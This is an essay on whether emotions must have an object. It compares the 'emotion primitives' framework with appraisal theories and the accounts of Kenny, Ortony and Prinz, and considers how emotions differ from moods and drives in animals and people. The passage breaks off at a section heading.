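# Must an emotion be about something? Object-directedness and appraisal as tests for emotion in animals and trained networks

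## What are the emotion primitives, and what do they leave out?

Emotions are states such as fear, anger, disgust and joy. They arise in response to something, change how a person or animal behaves and how its body works, and in people usually come with a feeling. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about their nature since the nineteenth century without agreeing on a definition. One old dispute is whether a creature without conscious feelings could still be afraid. Another is whether an emotion must be about something, as when a person is afraid of a dog, angry at a landlord or pleased with an exam result. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Many of them hold that every emotion must have it, and many psychologists add that the creature must have evaluated what the emotion is about, consciously or not.

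The disagreement matters in practice because biologists now look for emotions in animals that cannot describe them, even flies and worms, and need a way to recognise them. *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) guides much of this work. It lists four general properties of emotion states, called emotion primitives: scalability, valence, persistence and generalization. The list does not require an emotion to be about something or to involve an evaluation.

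### The emotion as a central state

Anderson and Adolphs treat an emotion as a central state, an internal condition of the nervous system that particular stimuli trigger. This state causes several things at once, including behaviour, changes in heart rate, hormones and attention, and, in humans, feelings. The American psychologist William James had proposed in 1884 that a man who meets a bear feels afraid because he runs. On the central-state view, the man's fear comes first and causes both his running and his feeling. An animal could therefore be in the same state, and run, without feeling anything.

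Anderson and Adolphs want a test for emotions like the one geneticists applied to the fruit fly's body clock. Altering components of the clock itself shifted many daily rhythms together, while altering one of its outputs changed only that output. Disturbing an emotional state should likewise change its various effects in parallel. By 2014 fly researchers had something close to this in a small cluster of neurons that release the peptide tachykinin. Activating or inhibiting the cluster changed the levels of several distinct aggressive behaviours together and in the same direction.

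### The four properties

Scalability means that the state comes in degrees, and that a large enough change in degree can produce a different kind of behaviour. For example, an octopus camouflages itself when it detects a distant threat, then squirts ink and jets away as the threat gets closer.

Valence is the positive or negative character of the state. Because a worm cannot report whether an odour is pleasant, Anderson and Adolphs look for behaviours that form opposed pairs, an idea they take from Darwin. The simplest pair is approach and withdrawal, which the roundworm *C. elegans* shows towards different smells. Another possible pair occurs in male fruit flies, which extend one wing sideways and vibrate it to court a female, and raise both wings upright to threaten another male. Anderson and Adolphs concede that opposed behaviours do not always have opposite valence. In humans, fearful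 expressions widen the eyes and nostrils and disgusted expressions narrow them, yet both emotions are negative.

A state has persistence if it outlasts the stimulus that set it off. Flies remain more active after a series of air puffs, and dopamine controls how long this lasts. According to Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, more or stronger puffs make the activity last longer, so the experiment is also relevant to scalability.

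Generalization covers three distinct things. The first is carry-over between contexts, where a state that arose in one situation affects what the animal does in another. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees made more pessimistic choices about an ambiguous odour that had nothing to do with the shaking. The second is the range of causes. Many different stimuli can produce the same state, including some for which the resulting behaviour is useless. Darwin's example is an adult cat that kneads a soft blanket with the paw movements that once made its mother's milk flow. Learning widens this range, as when an animal that has received shocks along with a tone comes to freeze at the tone alone. The third is the range of effects. A fear-like state can produce freezing or flight, along with a rise in stress hormones, a faster heart rate and higher blood pressure.

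Reflexes lack most of these properties. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) gives the example of the knee jerk, which has a single kind of cause, moves only the leg, and either happens or does not. The 2014 list was meant mainly to distinguish emotions from reflexes. If an insect jumps when a shadow passes over it, an observer can't tell from the jump alone whether it was a reflex or a sign of emotion. But if the insect stays agitated after the shadow has gone and behaves differently around food, a simple reflex is a poor explanation. Experimenters have since run a version of this test on flies.

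Anderson and Adolphs also meant the list to be usable without settling questions about feelings. At present, feelings can be studied only through verbal report, so defining emotion by them would limit the science of emotion to humans. In a later essay for the Simons Foundation about their book *The Neuroscience of Emotion*, they compare emotion with vision and memory, which neuroscientists study in animals without first deciding what the animals consciously experience. They think a fly's response to an overhead shadow justifies the term "emotion primitive" because scalability, persistence and generalization distinguish it from a simple reflex.

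It is less clear how many of the properties a state must have. Anderson and Adolphs recommend starting with behaviours that show "some or all" of them. On Paul and Mendl's stricter reading, a species that shows all four has a capacity for emotion in a broad sense. The difference hardly matters to whether an emotion must have an object, since no combination of the four requires the state to be about something.

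### A trigger is not yet an object

*What is An Emotion?* (Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, 2019) discusses a woman who notices a threatening figure nearby on a dark street, speeds up, and keeps walking fast for several minutes after the encounter ends. Suppose the sound of footsteps first alarmed her. The footsteps are the elicitor of her fear; an elicitor is whatever causes an emotion, whether or not the emotion is about it. Too much coffee earlier in the evening may also have contributed. But she is afraid of the man, not of the coffee or the sound. He is the particular object of her fear, the thing, event or situation that the fear is about. To fear him is to take him to be dangerous. Danger is the formal object of fear, the evaluative property that every fear ascribes to its particular object, whether a man, a dog or a cliff edge.

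When a woman sees a man close by and coming towards her, with nobody else about, appraisal is the process, conscious or not, that evaluates the situation in relation to her goals or needs. If she gets home safely but stays on edge all evening about nothing in particular, she is in a mood, a lasting positive or negative state that appears to have no particular object. If she had gone out because she was hungry, her hunger was a drive, a state that reflects a bodily need and motivates behaviour that meets it.

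The 2014 definition describes an emotion as a state "triggered by specific stimuli". A trigger is an elicitor, which need not be what the emotion is about. In one of Anderson and Adolphs's examples of persistence, researchers used light to briefly switch on a group of neurons that control courtship song in flies, and the flies went on singing for minutes. The light elicited the song, but if the flies were courting anything, it was not the light. Something similar can happen in people. Adolphs mentions that a dose of the peptide cholecystokinin can bring on a panic attack. Such a panic can be intense and unpleasant, outlast its onset and affect everything the person does next, without being about the peptide.

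An emotion can also have an object when there is no obvious stimulus. People become emotional about things they only remember, expect or imagine, such as their own deaths. Anderson and Adolphs treat this as a wider range of causes for emotions in humans. It seems at least as natural to describe it in terms of objects, because someone who lies awake dreading death is afraid of something definite, even though there may be nothing in the bedroom that set off the fear.

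In the 2019 exchange, the moderator, physicist Leonard Mlodinow, compared the woman on the street to a fruit fly that speeds up after a threat and keeps moving fast for several minutes. Adolphs answered that both exhibit fear, though the woman's state takes in far more information. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who holds that brains construct emotions out of concepts, replied that fear in either case is an observer's inference. Neither addressed whether the fly's fast walking, minutes later, is still about the threat, as the woman's fear may still be about the man.

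The shaken bees raise a harder problem. Carry-over between contexts counts in favour of calling a state an emotion, but it means that the state affects responses to things that had no part in causing it, and moods do this too. Adolphs, who includes agitated bees among his examples, now writes that such wider effects on judgement and behaviour are in many cases due to a mood or some other affective state rather than an emotion proper. Hunger raises a similar problem. Anderson and Adolphs used the hungry fly's heightened response to sugar to illustrate how emotion states alter sensory processing, and noted that hunger is sometimes called a "homeostatic emotion".

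### What the 2014 paper made of appraisal

Anderson and Adolphs discuss appraisal theories of emotion in a separate box in their paper. They describe these theories as holding that an organism evaluates a stimulus continuously and in context, through a series of checks, so that the emotion develops in layers, which they compare to a connoisseur tasting a good wine. They accept much of this. They find some evidence of step-by-step evaluation in the timing of human facial expressions, and simpler examples in animal behaviour, such as the fleeing octopus. They also agree that emotions coordinate behaviour, body and brain. But they reject the appraisal theorists' view that bodily changes, behaviour and feeling are parts of the emotion, and count them as its effects instead.

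That objection concerns the effects of the state, but appraisal is among its causes. Someone could agree that running and trembling are effects of fear and still insist that a state is fear only if an appraisal of danger produced it. So the box contains no reason for leaving evaluation off the list of primitives.

The purpose of the list doesn't give a reason to leave out evaluation either, because evaluation also separates emotions from reflexes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* describes two people who lose their jobs, one of whom is angry and the other delighted, depending on how each sees the event. A startle or an eye-blink is a direct response to its stimulus and doesn't depend on such an evaluation. Paul and Mendl's account of the ordinary meaning of the English word "emotion" includes the condition that the event usually matters to the individual's goals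 or well-being. The most likely reason for the omission is that evaluation is hard to measure. A camera can record how fast a fly runs and for how long, but it is much harder to measure how the fly evaluated the air puff.

Valence may already contain a minimal evaluation, as a defender of the four primitives could argue, since a worm that withdraws from an odour has in some sense registered it as bad. But withdrawal alone does not show whether the worm distinguishes a novel odour from a familiar one, or a threat it can control from one it cannot. Appraisal theorists explain the differences between emotions by dimensions such as novelty and control, which they call appraisal variables.

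### The longer lists

Four years later, Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler published *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018). In it, they imagine alien scientists who have no concept of conscious experience and try to explain the behaviour of people and animals on Earth. The aliens would have to suppose that internal states help produce complex behaviour, and one class of these states would roughly correspond to emotions. To pick out that class, Adolphs and Andler drew up a longer provisional list of features, most of which any emotion should show. The new list is also meant to do more than the earlier one, by distinguishing emotions from other cognitive states, such as attention and memory, as well as from reflexes.

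In a comment published with the article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino summarised the features. Emotions vary in intensity, are positive or negative, require an appraisal of the stimulus, last from seconds to minutes, have many possible causes and effects, involve the whole organism, interrupt other activity but allow some regulation, and can communicate through their expression. Scarantino thought these looked like platitudes of everyday psychology. Adolphs and Andler replied that one has to start somewhere and that later research would surely revise the list. They did not dispute that appraisal belonged on it, and they write in the article that the list includes aspects of appraisal and motivation. But they refuse to build a theory of emotion on appraisal or any other single property, because they consider that premature.

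This repaired part of the omission by including evaluation, although Scarantino's phrase would fit a bare verdict of good or bad as well as the fuller assessment that appraisal theorists have in mind. His summary also doesn't require the resulting state to be about what the creature appraised, and a state can result from an appraisal without being about the thing appraised. The woman on the dark street appraised a man as dangerous, and her jumpiness at home is a result of that appraisal but may be about nothing.

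Adolphs and Andler borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A dermatologist may be unable to tell a sunburn from an identical chemical burn, yet only the burn caused by the sun is a sunburn. They conclude that mental states, too, cannot be identified without reference to the world. The example also shows that a state can have a cause without being about that cause, since a sunburn is not about the sun. If researchers identify fear by its causes and history, they will learn its elicitor but may still not know its object.

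Some later work has left even appraisal out of the working criteria. In *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) define emotions as states that arise from the appraisal of stimuli bearing on an individual's goals, needs and well-being. They also list object-directedness among the core questions that the main traditions of emotion theory have tried to answer. Yet the seven "building blocks" they use to distinguish emotions from reflexes are persistence, scalability, valence, generalization, global coordination, automaticity and social communication. Researchers could therefore find that an insect scores well on all seven without checking whether its state involves an appraisal or has an object.

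Adolphs has meanwhile moved the other way. His newest provisional list, published in September 2026, adds a representation of what the emotion is about. He calls this a pushmi-pullyu representation, a term from the philosophy of mind for a single representation that both describes the situation and specifies how to act. In the same paper, he excludes hunger, thirst and pain from the emotions on the grounds that they are not about a stimulus in the environment, and moods on the grounds that they do not come in short episodes.

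One of the two original proposers now includes having an object in the list of primitives. But he equates what an emotion is about with the situation that causes it. The two are roughly the same for a mouse under the shadow of a hawk, but they differ for a fly that sings after a flash of light or a person who panics after a dose of cholecystokinin. His survey of emotional behaviour from flies to humans gives no way to find out what an animal's state is about in such cases.

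## Why do appraisal theories say that an emotion must have an object?

In the 1960s, philosophers widely accepted that an emotion must have an object, and that its object is different from its cause, even when one event happens to be both. Ellis (1970) described this view in *Causes and Objects of Emotions* in order to attack it, focusing on the version in Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). Carranza-Pinedo, writing recently about emotion in animals in *Rethinking Core Affect*, still cites Kenny for the standard view that emotions are directed towards particular stimuli.

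### Kenny's distinction between cause and object

Suppose a neighbour tells a man that a savage dog is loose in the park, and the man becomes afraid to walk there. The remark caused his fear, but he is afraid of the dog, not the remark. If the neighbour was mistaken, the fear still has a real cause, but its object is a dog that was never there.

Kenny's test for distinguishing an emotion's cause from its object starts with a sentence saying that someone felt an emotion because of something. If the sentence could be true even though the person neither knew nor believed that the thing was so, it gives a cause; otherwise, it mentions the object. A man can be melancholy because of his liver trouble without knowing about it, so the liver trouble is only a cause. The man in the park can likewise stay afraid after forgetting who told him about the dog, but only if he still believes that there is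 a dog.

Kenny also analysed emotions by their formal objects. Magalotti and Kriegel, in *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, compare danger, the formal object of fear, with truth, which they treat as the formal object of belief. A belief is justified if it is likely to be true. Similarly, an onrushing truck justifies fear, but a peanut rolling across the floor does not. *The objects of emotions* (2009) argues that a formal object also restricts what an emotion can be about. If a lottery winner says that her winnings make her sad, people will want to know why. Metapsychology's review of *Action, Emotion and Will* suggests that she may have joined a cult that considers wealth hateful.

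Ellis doubted that Kenny's test worked. He imagined a wartime leader who learns that his generals' incompetence has lost another position. The leader goes white, grits his teeth and bawls at his secretary for standing around. Ellis thought nothing could settle whether the leader is angry with the secretary because of the generals, or angry about the generals and taking it out on the secretary. In a second version, the news makes the leader irritable, and hours later he flies into a rage on seeing the secretary idle. Here the generals' incompetence is clearly a cause of the rage, but Kenny's test mistakenly makes it the object, because the explanation would be wrong if the leader did not believe that his generals were incompetent.

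The leader's later rage resembles the pessimism of the shaken honeybees, except that someone could at least ask him what he was angry about.

Ellis concluded that people can sometimes distinguish an emotion's object from its cause and sometimes cannot, because ordinary talk about emotions is too imprecise for any test to decide every case. The dog and the rumour are still clear cases. Kenny's test is harder to use in research on animals because it depends on what the creature believes, and finding out what a fly believes about an air puff is at least as hard as finding out what it is afraid of.

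Kenny wrote that an animal may be unafraid because it doesn't know it is in danger, or afraid because it wrongly thinks it is. He also held that when someone does not act on a feeling, only the accompanying thoughts can connect it to an object. So if a creature cannot report its thoughts, any evidence that its feeling has an object would have to come from its behavior.

### How appraisal is meant to work

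Griffiths, in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal*, calls appraisal theories the closest scientific equivalent of the theories that have dominated the philosophy of emotion since the 1960s. Appraisal theorists, however, begin with what causes emotions. According to Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, they make two basic assumptions. The first is that situations and emotional responses go together in regular ways, so that situations that make people want to attack have something in common and differ from those that make people want to run. The second is that a mental process, appraisal, is responsible for these regularities. For a dangerous dog to frighten a man, he must detect in some way that it is dangerous.

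What he detects is a relation between the dog and his own goals, expectations and abilities. Moors gives five appraisal variables that most of the theories share:

- goal relevance: whether the event matters to one of the person's goals
- goal congruence: whether it helps or harms that goal
- expectancy: whether it fits what the person expected
- agency: whether the person caused it
- control: whether the person can control its consequences

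Griffiths mentions another variable, whether someone in the situation has violated a norm. Because the variables are relational, one event can produce opposite emotions. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* (Ortony, 2025) gives the example of the 2022 World Cup final, which Argentina won on penalties. Both teams saw the same shootout, but the Argentinians probably appraised the result as getting something they badly wanted, and the French as failing to get it.

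Theorists disagree about how appraisal leads to an emotion. The psychologist Richard Lazarus used six variables and summarised the pattern for each emotion as a core relational theme. The theme of fear is facing a danger, the theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss, and the theme of anger is "a demeaning offence against me and mine". Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, points out that these themes are what philosophers have traditionally called formal objects. She criticises the assumption behind them that every emotion concerns something that bears directly on well-being.

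Klaus Scherer, another appraisal theorist, holds that each appraisal value changes part of the response, and that the emotion is the combination of these changes. His theory therefore allows for a very large number of emotions, rather than a few named kinds. A person can check the variables in sequence, and the early results affect the body and behaviour before the later checks are complete. Those effects feed back into the appraisal and start a new cycle. A man who hears barking might tense up before he has worked out whether the dog is behind a fence, and his tension might make the dog seem more threatening.

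The OCC model, named after Ortony, Clore and Collins, groups emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, an agent's action, or an object, such as a person or thing they like or dislike. Kenny uses "object" more broadly, for whatever an emotion is about, which can include an event or an action. The OCC model treats anger as a compound of displeasure at an event and disapproval of somebody's action.

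### One dog, several emotions

Suppose the man goes into the park after all and a large dog runs at him. This matters to him because he does not want to be bitten. The bite hasn't happened yet but seems likely. Nobody has set the dog on him, and he can't outrun it or fight it off. An appraisal theorist would expect fear. If the man were watching the dog through a locked window, the event would not be relevant to his goals, and Moors notes that an appraisal of irrelevance does not produce an emotional response.

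If he now has a stout stick and some experience of driving dogs away, he is more likely to stand and shout than to run, although only the value of control has changed. In one version of the theory that Moors describes, a threat to a goal first produces a general tendency to undo the threat, which becomes a tendency to dominate when control is high. According to Griffiths, Lazarus's account of anger similarly includes the angry person's recognition that aggression might work. Griffiths also cites a study in which Nancy Stein and colleagues asked people about emotions they had experienced. The possibility of restitution or compensation after a loss was an important predictor of anger rather than sadness.

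If the man sees the owner let the dog off its lead and urge it on, the variable that changes is whether someone has violated a norm. The man may still be afraid of the dog, but he is now also angry with the owner. If instead the dog reaches the end of a chain a yard from his leg, the bite he expected doesn't come and he feels relief, which Ortony, Clore and Collins characterise as a positive feeling that an undesirable event one had envisaged did not happen. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the situation and measuring behaviour or physiology, without relying on people's explanations of their own feelings.

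The man's anger at the owner and his relief are better evidence for the object requirement than the change in control. To be angry with the owner, he must connect the dog's release with a particular person. His relief is about a bite that never happened, which would not appear in a full description of what is in front of him, a dog on a taut chain.

Control is different because a creature's sense of control need not concern any one thing. Fear and anger can be equally unpleasant and involve equal arousal, and appraisal theorists distinguish them by whether the creature assesses the stimulus as dangerous or offensive. Carranza-Pinedo proposes adding another dimension, dominance, which is how capable an animal perceives itself to be of obtaining rewards or overcoming punishments. An animal could see itself as having little control in general, so a difference in control might distinguish a fear-like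 state from an anger-like one even if neither had a particular object.

### What is lost without the object

Deonna and Scherer (2010), in *The Case of the Disappearing Intentional Object*, review theories that omit or play down the object of emotion. They think William James and Stanley Schachter omitted it unintentionally, while Lisa Feldman Barrett seems to them determined to deny that it is central. Griffiths plays it down on the grounds that the objects of emotions do not qualify as intentional. Deonna and Scherer consider the resulting debates fruitless. They see emotion as an adaptive mechanism for coping with events relevant to an organism's life, and they argue that omitting the object adds little to our understanding of that mechanism.

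An emotion's object might matter to its function. If a mouse saw a hawk and only became agitated, its state could still have all four emotion primitives: it could be intense, unpleasant and persistent, and could affect many kinds of behaviour. But agitation alone would not direct the mouse away from the hawk. For that, something in the mouse must link its state to the hawk's position.

It is less clear that the link must be part of the emotion. Adolphs and Andler say that when an animal flees a predator, fear supplies the motivation to get away from it, while other sensorimotor processes determine whether the animal turns left or right. A defender of the four primitives could go further and say that fear supplies only the urgency, while vision supplies the target. The mouse would cope with the hawk just as well. But Adolphs and Andler describe the motivation as one to get away *from the predator*,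 which already includes the target. If fear motivated only faster movement, it would be hard to distinguish from general arousal. Deonna and Scherer's point about function is therefore good evidence that a useful emotion must somehow work together with information about its target, but it doesn't show that the emotion itself must carry that information.

Ortony argues that emotions are always about something, because an emotion depends on an appraisal, an appraisal is a cognition, and cognitions are always about something. His example is a young man who is proud of having saved a child from drowning. The man's pride depends on his belief that he saved the child, and both are about the rescue. Ortony thinks the object of an emotion is always the same as the object of the appraisal it depends on, though he says he can't give a detailed justification in the article.

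The step from an appraisal having an object to the emotion having one needs an argument, because an effect is not usually about what its cause is about. The belief that one is late can cause a headache, but the headache is not about being late. Ortony would call the lingering jumpiness of the woman from the dark street a mood, but this presupposes the distinction between moods and emotions that the argument is meant to support.

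A better reason for accepting the step is that an emotion often changes when the appraisal does. If the young man learns that the child was never in danger, he has nothing left to be proud of. Someone angry about a broken promise may stop being angry on learning that an accident prevented the other person from keeping it. In these cases the appraisal seems to sustain the emotion as well as start it, whereas a headache does not go away when the person who has it learns that he was on time after all. The dependence is not perfect. Ortony mentions people with a fear of flying who come to believe that nothing bad will happen but remain afraid, because they cannot abandon the thought that something will.

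### Ortony's five conditions

Having an object is the first of five conditions that Ortony proposes as individually necessary for an emotion and, he hopes, jointly sufficient. The others are personal significance, valence, conscious experience and insuppressibility. Personal significance means the person must care about the object. Someone of modest means may feel nothing when about to lose a one-dollar bet but would feel anxious about losing five hundred dollars. Insuppressibility means people cannot normally start or stop an emotion by choosing to, though they can bring one on indirectly by recalling an insult or a prize.

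Ortony leaves bodily changes and facial expressions out of his definition of emotion. They are common and easy to notice when an emotion is strong, but he thinks a mild emotion, such as quiet satisfaction at having solved a puzzle, can occur without them. His definition therefore excludes much of what biologists measure. It also requires conscious experience, which Anderson and Adolphs set aside. But someone could agree with Ortony that an emotion must have an object and still allow that a creature might have an emotion unconsciously.

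Ortony presents the definition as a proposal about how scientists should use the word "emotion". He compares it with the International Astronomical Union's 2006 decision to require planets to meet three conditions, which demoted Pluto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such definitions prescriptive, because they aim to be theoretically useful even if they conflict with some ordinary intuitions. Moors makes a similar admission about appraisal theory, where several theorists accept that any criterion for emotion involves some choice that experiments cannot test. So Ortony's definition can't show that Anderson and Adolphs are mistaken about emotion. The case for adopting it would depend on whether it groups states more usefully than the four primitives do.

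### Appraisal without judgement

Appraisal theorists need not hold that appraising a dog as dangerous means judging it to be dangerous in the way an adult human does. If it did mean that, few animals could be afraid. Many philosophers did treat emotions as judgements, and Robert Solomon wrote that a person who is demonstrably ignorant of certain facts cannot have certain emotions. Moors, however, writes that appraisal can be automatic, that it can retrieve a stored evaluation instead of working out a new one, and that it can use perceptual or bodily representations as well as sentence-like ones.

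Griffiths gives evidence that people appraise things at more than one level. Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms so briefly that they could identify the pictures no better than chance. People with a snake phobia still showed more arousal, measured by skin conductance, when the picture was of a snake, and people with a spider phobia did when it was of a spider. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found two kinds of route to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. A fast route carries barely processed information from the thalamus, and slower ones pass through the sensory cortex. Appraisals at different levels can also conflict, as when someone knows that the cockroach in his drink is sterile but still finds the drink disgusting.

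Griffiths thinks that these low-level appraisals differ in kind from judgements. In one of his examples, a footballer loses the ball because an opponent grabs his shirt, and he turns on the opponent angrily. Griffiths argues that it would be misleading to say that some region of the player's brain believes there has been a demeaning offence. A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire, but this appraisal prepares the player for aggression directly. It both describes the situation and specifies the response, much like the pushmi-pullyu representation on Adolphs's latest list. Such appraisals also lead to conclusions that do not follow logically. An unexpected poke in the back isn't necessarily an insult, but the automatic system reliably treats it as one.

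Griffiths reads Lazarus's themes as descriptions of what matters to the organism in its environment, which may not correspond to anything the organism thinks. A person's low-level shame may respond to simple cues of social standing, while their conscious shame involves a local idea of dishonour. Both track the situation that Lazarus describes as failing to live up to an ego-ideal. On this reading, a crow that takes cover from a hawk can track danger without having a concept of it.

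This weaker kind of appraisal keeps the formal object, but it is less clear that it keeps the particular one. Griffiths says that the emotional response is "in some sense" directed at the features of the environment that elicit it, and that the object of the phobic people's response was the thing they failed to recognise. The skin-conductance results show that the kind of picture mattered, but not that the arousal was directed at the picture, because sweating has no direction. The footballer is a better case, since he turns towards one opponent and not another. If low-level appraisal has a particular object, an observer could hope to find it in this kind of orientation.

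### How a racing heart could represent danger

In *Gut Reactions*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further in separating appraisal from judgement. He agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, but he also thinks they are appraisals. To explain how they can be both, he borrows a theory of representation from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a mental state represents something if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire, and also has the function of detecting it. Because it has that function, it can be wrong, which smoke can't be. In Prinz's phrase, a mental representation is "set up to be set off by" what it represents. For example, learning sets up a person's concept of a dog to respond to dogs. If a wolf activates it, the concept still represents dogs, and the person has made a mistake.

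Pineda (2015), in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*, explains how Prinz applies this to fear. A racing heart and other bodily changes set off fear, so fear *registers* them. But it *represents* danger, because it evolved to detect danger rather than to inform animals about their hearts. It would make little sense to run away because one's heart was racing. Prinz calls fear, understood this way, an embodied appraisal.

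Pineda objects that Prinz's view gets the order of events wrong. A racing heart is useful in danger because it prepares the animal to run. On Prinz's view the heart races first and the fear follows, so the body prepares for a danger before the animal has any mental state that represents it. Prinz could answer that an earlier process in the brain has already detected the danger. But then that process looks like the appraisal, which brings Prinz closer to Pineda's own view that emotions are appraisals but not embodied ones.

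It is also unclear how precise such a representation can be. Prinz gives the example of a frog, which strikes at a pellet as readily as at a fly. The state that triggers the strike might represent flies, insects, food or small dark things in the air. He thinks that evolutionary history and the frog's behaviour rule out some of these, since there were no pellets in the frog's ancestral past and the frog tries to eat what it catches. He accepts that some ambiguity may remain. Similarly, a fly's response to a shadow might represent a predator, danger in general or only a sudden loss of light.

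Even if Prinz is right about danger, his embodied appraisal does not identify what is dangerous. The same racing heart could accompany fear of a dog or of a cliff. Prinz adds a "valence marker" to explain why emotions motivate action, but in a negative emotion the marker is a command to end the emotional state itself, so it does not identify the dog either. Something else, such as the sight of the dog, would have to supply the particular object.

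Prinz accepts that drugs can produce emotions by acting directly on the body. When a dose of cholecystokinin sets off a panic attack, his theory implies that the panic falsely represents danger, just as the dog concept misrepresents a wolf when a wolf triggers it. The panic would have a formal object, danger, but no particular object. If Prinz is right, a state could therefore represent danger and still fail the test of object-directedness.

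### The case for leaving the requirement out

Adolphs and Andler accept that brain states carry information about the world. They also credit appraisal theory with explaining what "relevance" means. That explanation is needed because every adaptation is relevant to survival in some way, so relevance alone would not distinguish emotions from other cognitive states. They refuse to build a theory on any single property, and they expect emotions to carry out their functions through many features working together.

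Adolphs and Andler's list of features is hard to apply to disputed cases because an emotion need not have every feature on it. They do not know whether to count spontaneous moods, or the feeling that moving music produces, as emotions. They are inclined to say that awe at music may not indicate an emotion if the feeling is the only evidence for one. An appraisal theorist would first ask what the awe was about.

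In his comment on their article, Andrea Scarantino doubts that one theory could cover everything people call emotion. He argues that the everyday category is too varied for any scientifically interesting generalisation to apply to all or even most of it. He suggests separate theories for narrower groups. One might cover intense, brief states that occur across species, involve subcortical circuits and arise from primitive pattern-matching appraisals. Another might cover milder, longer-lasting states that occur only in humans and arise from appraisals that depend on language. Researchers would use everyday ideas about emotion to pick out what to study, as astronomers once used everyday ideas about the night sky, and could abandon those ideas once they had a mature theory.

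Adolphs and Andler reply that duration and intensity are matters of degree, and that if emotions do cluster into groups, this will be a fact about nature and not a reason to use several methods. Neither side requires an emotion to have an object. But both of the groups that Scarantino sketches arise from appraisals, so pluralism about emotions is no reason to leave appraisal out. If pluralism is right, though, the object requirement may fit the language-dependent states but not the states that humans share with other species. Some philosophers go further and deny that human emotions have objects at all.

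Carranza-Pinedo, Krohs and Richter (2025), in *Towards a scientific definition of animal emotions*, treat appraisal as one mechanism among several. They argue that biologists infer emotions from behavioural, bodily and cognitive indicators, but that some of these occur in both good and bad situations, and some also occur without any emotion. They propose looking instead at the mechanisms that turn sensory input into behaviour during an emotional episode, starting from what psychologists know about people. Their proposal combines three families of theory. Broadly, innate theories explain emotions by inherited responses, appraisal theories by evaluation of the situation, and network theories by associations in memory. They describe emotions as short-term valenced experiences, a phrase that doesn't mention an object.

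Such a combination is compatible with appraisal theory as Moors describes it. She writes that most appraisal theorists do not regard appraisal as a necessary cause of the other components of emotion, because direct brain stimulation or imitation can also produce them. This is a problem for Ortony's argument, in which an emotion gets its object from the appraisal that underlies it. If light activates a fly's neurons and puts the fly into a fear-like state without any appraisal, the argument gives no reason to think that the state is about anything. An appraisal theorist could deny that the state is an emotion or accept that some emotions lack objects. Anderson and Adolphs would not have to choose, since the state could show all four primitives whether or not it had an object.

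## Does having an object separate emotions from moods and drives?

Textbooks usually separate emotions from moods by several features at once. *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (The Transmitter, 2025) summarises the undergraduate version, in which an emotion is an immediate response to an event or a thought, while a mood is diffuse, lasts a long time and has no identifiable trigger. Anger at being cut off in traffic is an emotion, and irritability for no apparent reason is a mood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that emotions are about something and moods typically are not.

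These features don't always go together. In *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, Ortony points out that some moods pass in a few minutes and some emotions last for hours. Having an object and lasting a long time therefore combine in four ways:

| | Brief | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **With an object** | anger at a driver | grief for a parent |
| **Without an object** | a sudden elation about nothing | a low mood that goes on all week |

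Ortony separates emotions from moods by whether they have an object. Sorting by duration would group a brief elated mood with brief anger, and long grief with a long low mood. He doesn't rely on triggers either, because people often know what caused a mood. For example, a woman may be depressed about a bill that the government failed to pass, which is an emotion. If the failure also leaves her in a depressed mood, in which everything seems a mess, the bill helped cause the mood, but it would be odd to say the mood is about the bill.

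Not every emotion has a matching mood. Ortony doubts that anyone can be in a proud, relieved or resentful mood. Mendelovici (2013), in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, observes that most moods have a matching emotion that feels similar, as an anxious mood feels like anxiety about an exam. So pride seems to need an object, while fear and anger resemble moods that lack one. Fear and anger are also the emotions that biologists most often look for in animals, so confusing emotions with moods is a particular risk in their research.

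### Four hard cases

A person with free-floating anxiety feels afraid but can't say of what. Cochrane, in *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*, accepts that such feelings sometimes have an object the person is unaware of, as when people think that "something just doesn't feel right" and suspect a reason they can't identify. But others are nervous for long periods without any sense of a hidden reason. Cochrane sees no need to suppose an unconscious object in these cases, since a body that has been tense often enough may simply stay tense.

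In his example of irritability, somebody steals a man's parking space, his computer crashes, and his boss gives him a tedious and urgent task. He deals with each problem and puts it out of his mind, but goes home so irritable that the slightest provocation will enrage him. Each frustration had an object and so will the next outburst, but the irritability in between seems to have none. The philosopher Michael Tye has suggested that some apparent moods are really emotions whose objects keep changing. Road rage, for instance, may be directed at one driver after another. An onlooker could find it hard to distinguish a series of brief bouts of anger from a single mood that makes each bout more likely.

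A widow's grief is about the spouse who died, but food, work and the weather may also seem flat to her for months. Ortony says that moods colour most of what a person experiences, so her grief looks like both an emotion and a mood. She may have an emotion and a mood that it caused, or a single emotion with very wide effects. Either way, her grief is about her spouse, so wide effects are no evidence that a state lacks an object. Someone who knew only that she had stopped eating and working could not tell whether she was grieving or depressed.

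Music can produce states with and without an object. A listener who admires a singer's phrasing has an emotion about the performance. Another listener becomes sad during a slow movement although she has lost nothing and loves the piece. The music causes her sadness, but it is hard to find anything the sadness is about. Adolphs and Andler hesitate to call such states emotions, partly because they have no obvious adaptive role. Under the object criterion, the second listener's sadness is a mood even if it ends with the movement. Anyone who thinks music obviously gives people emotions will count this against the criterion.

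### What moods could be about

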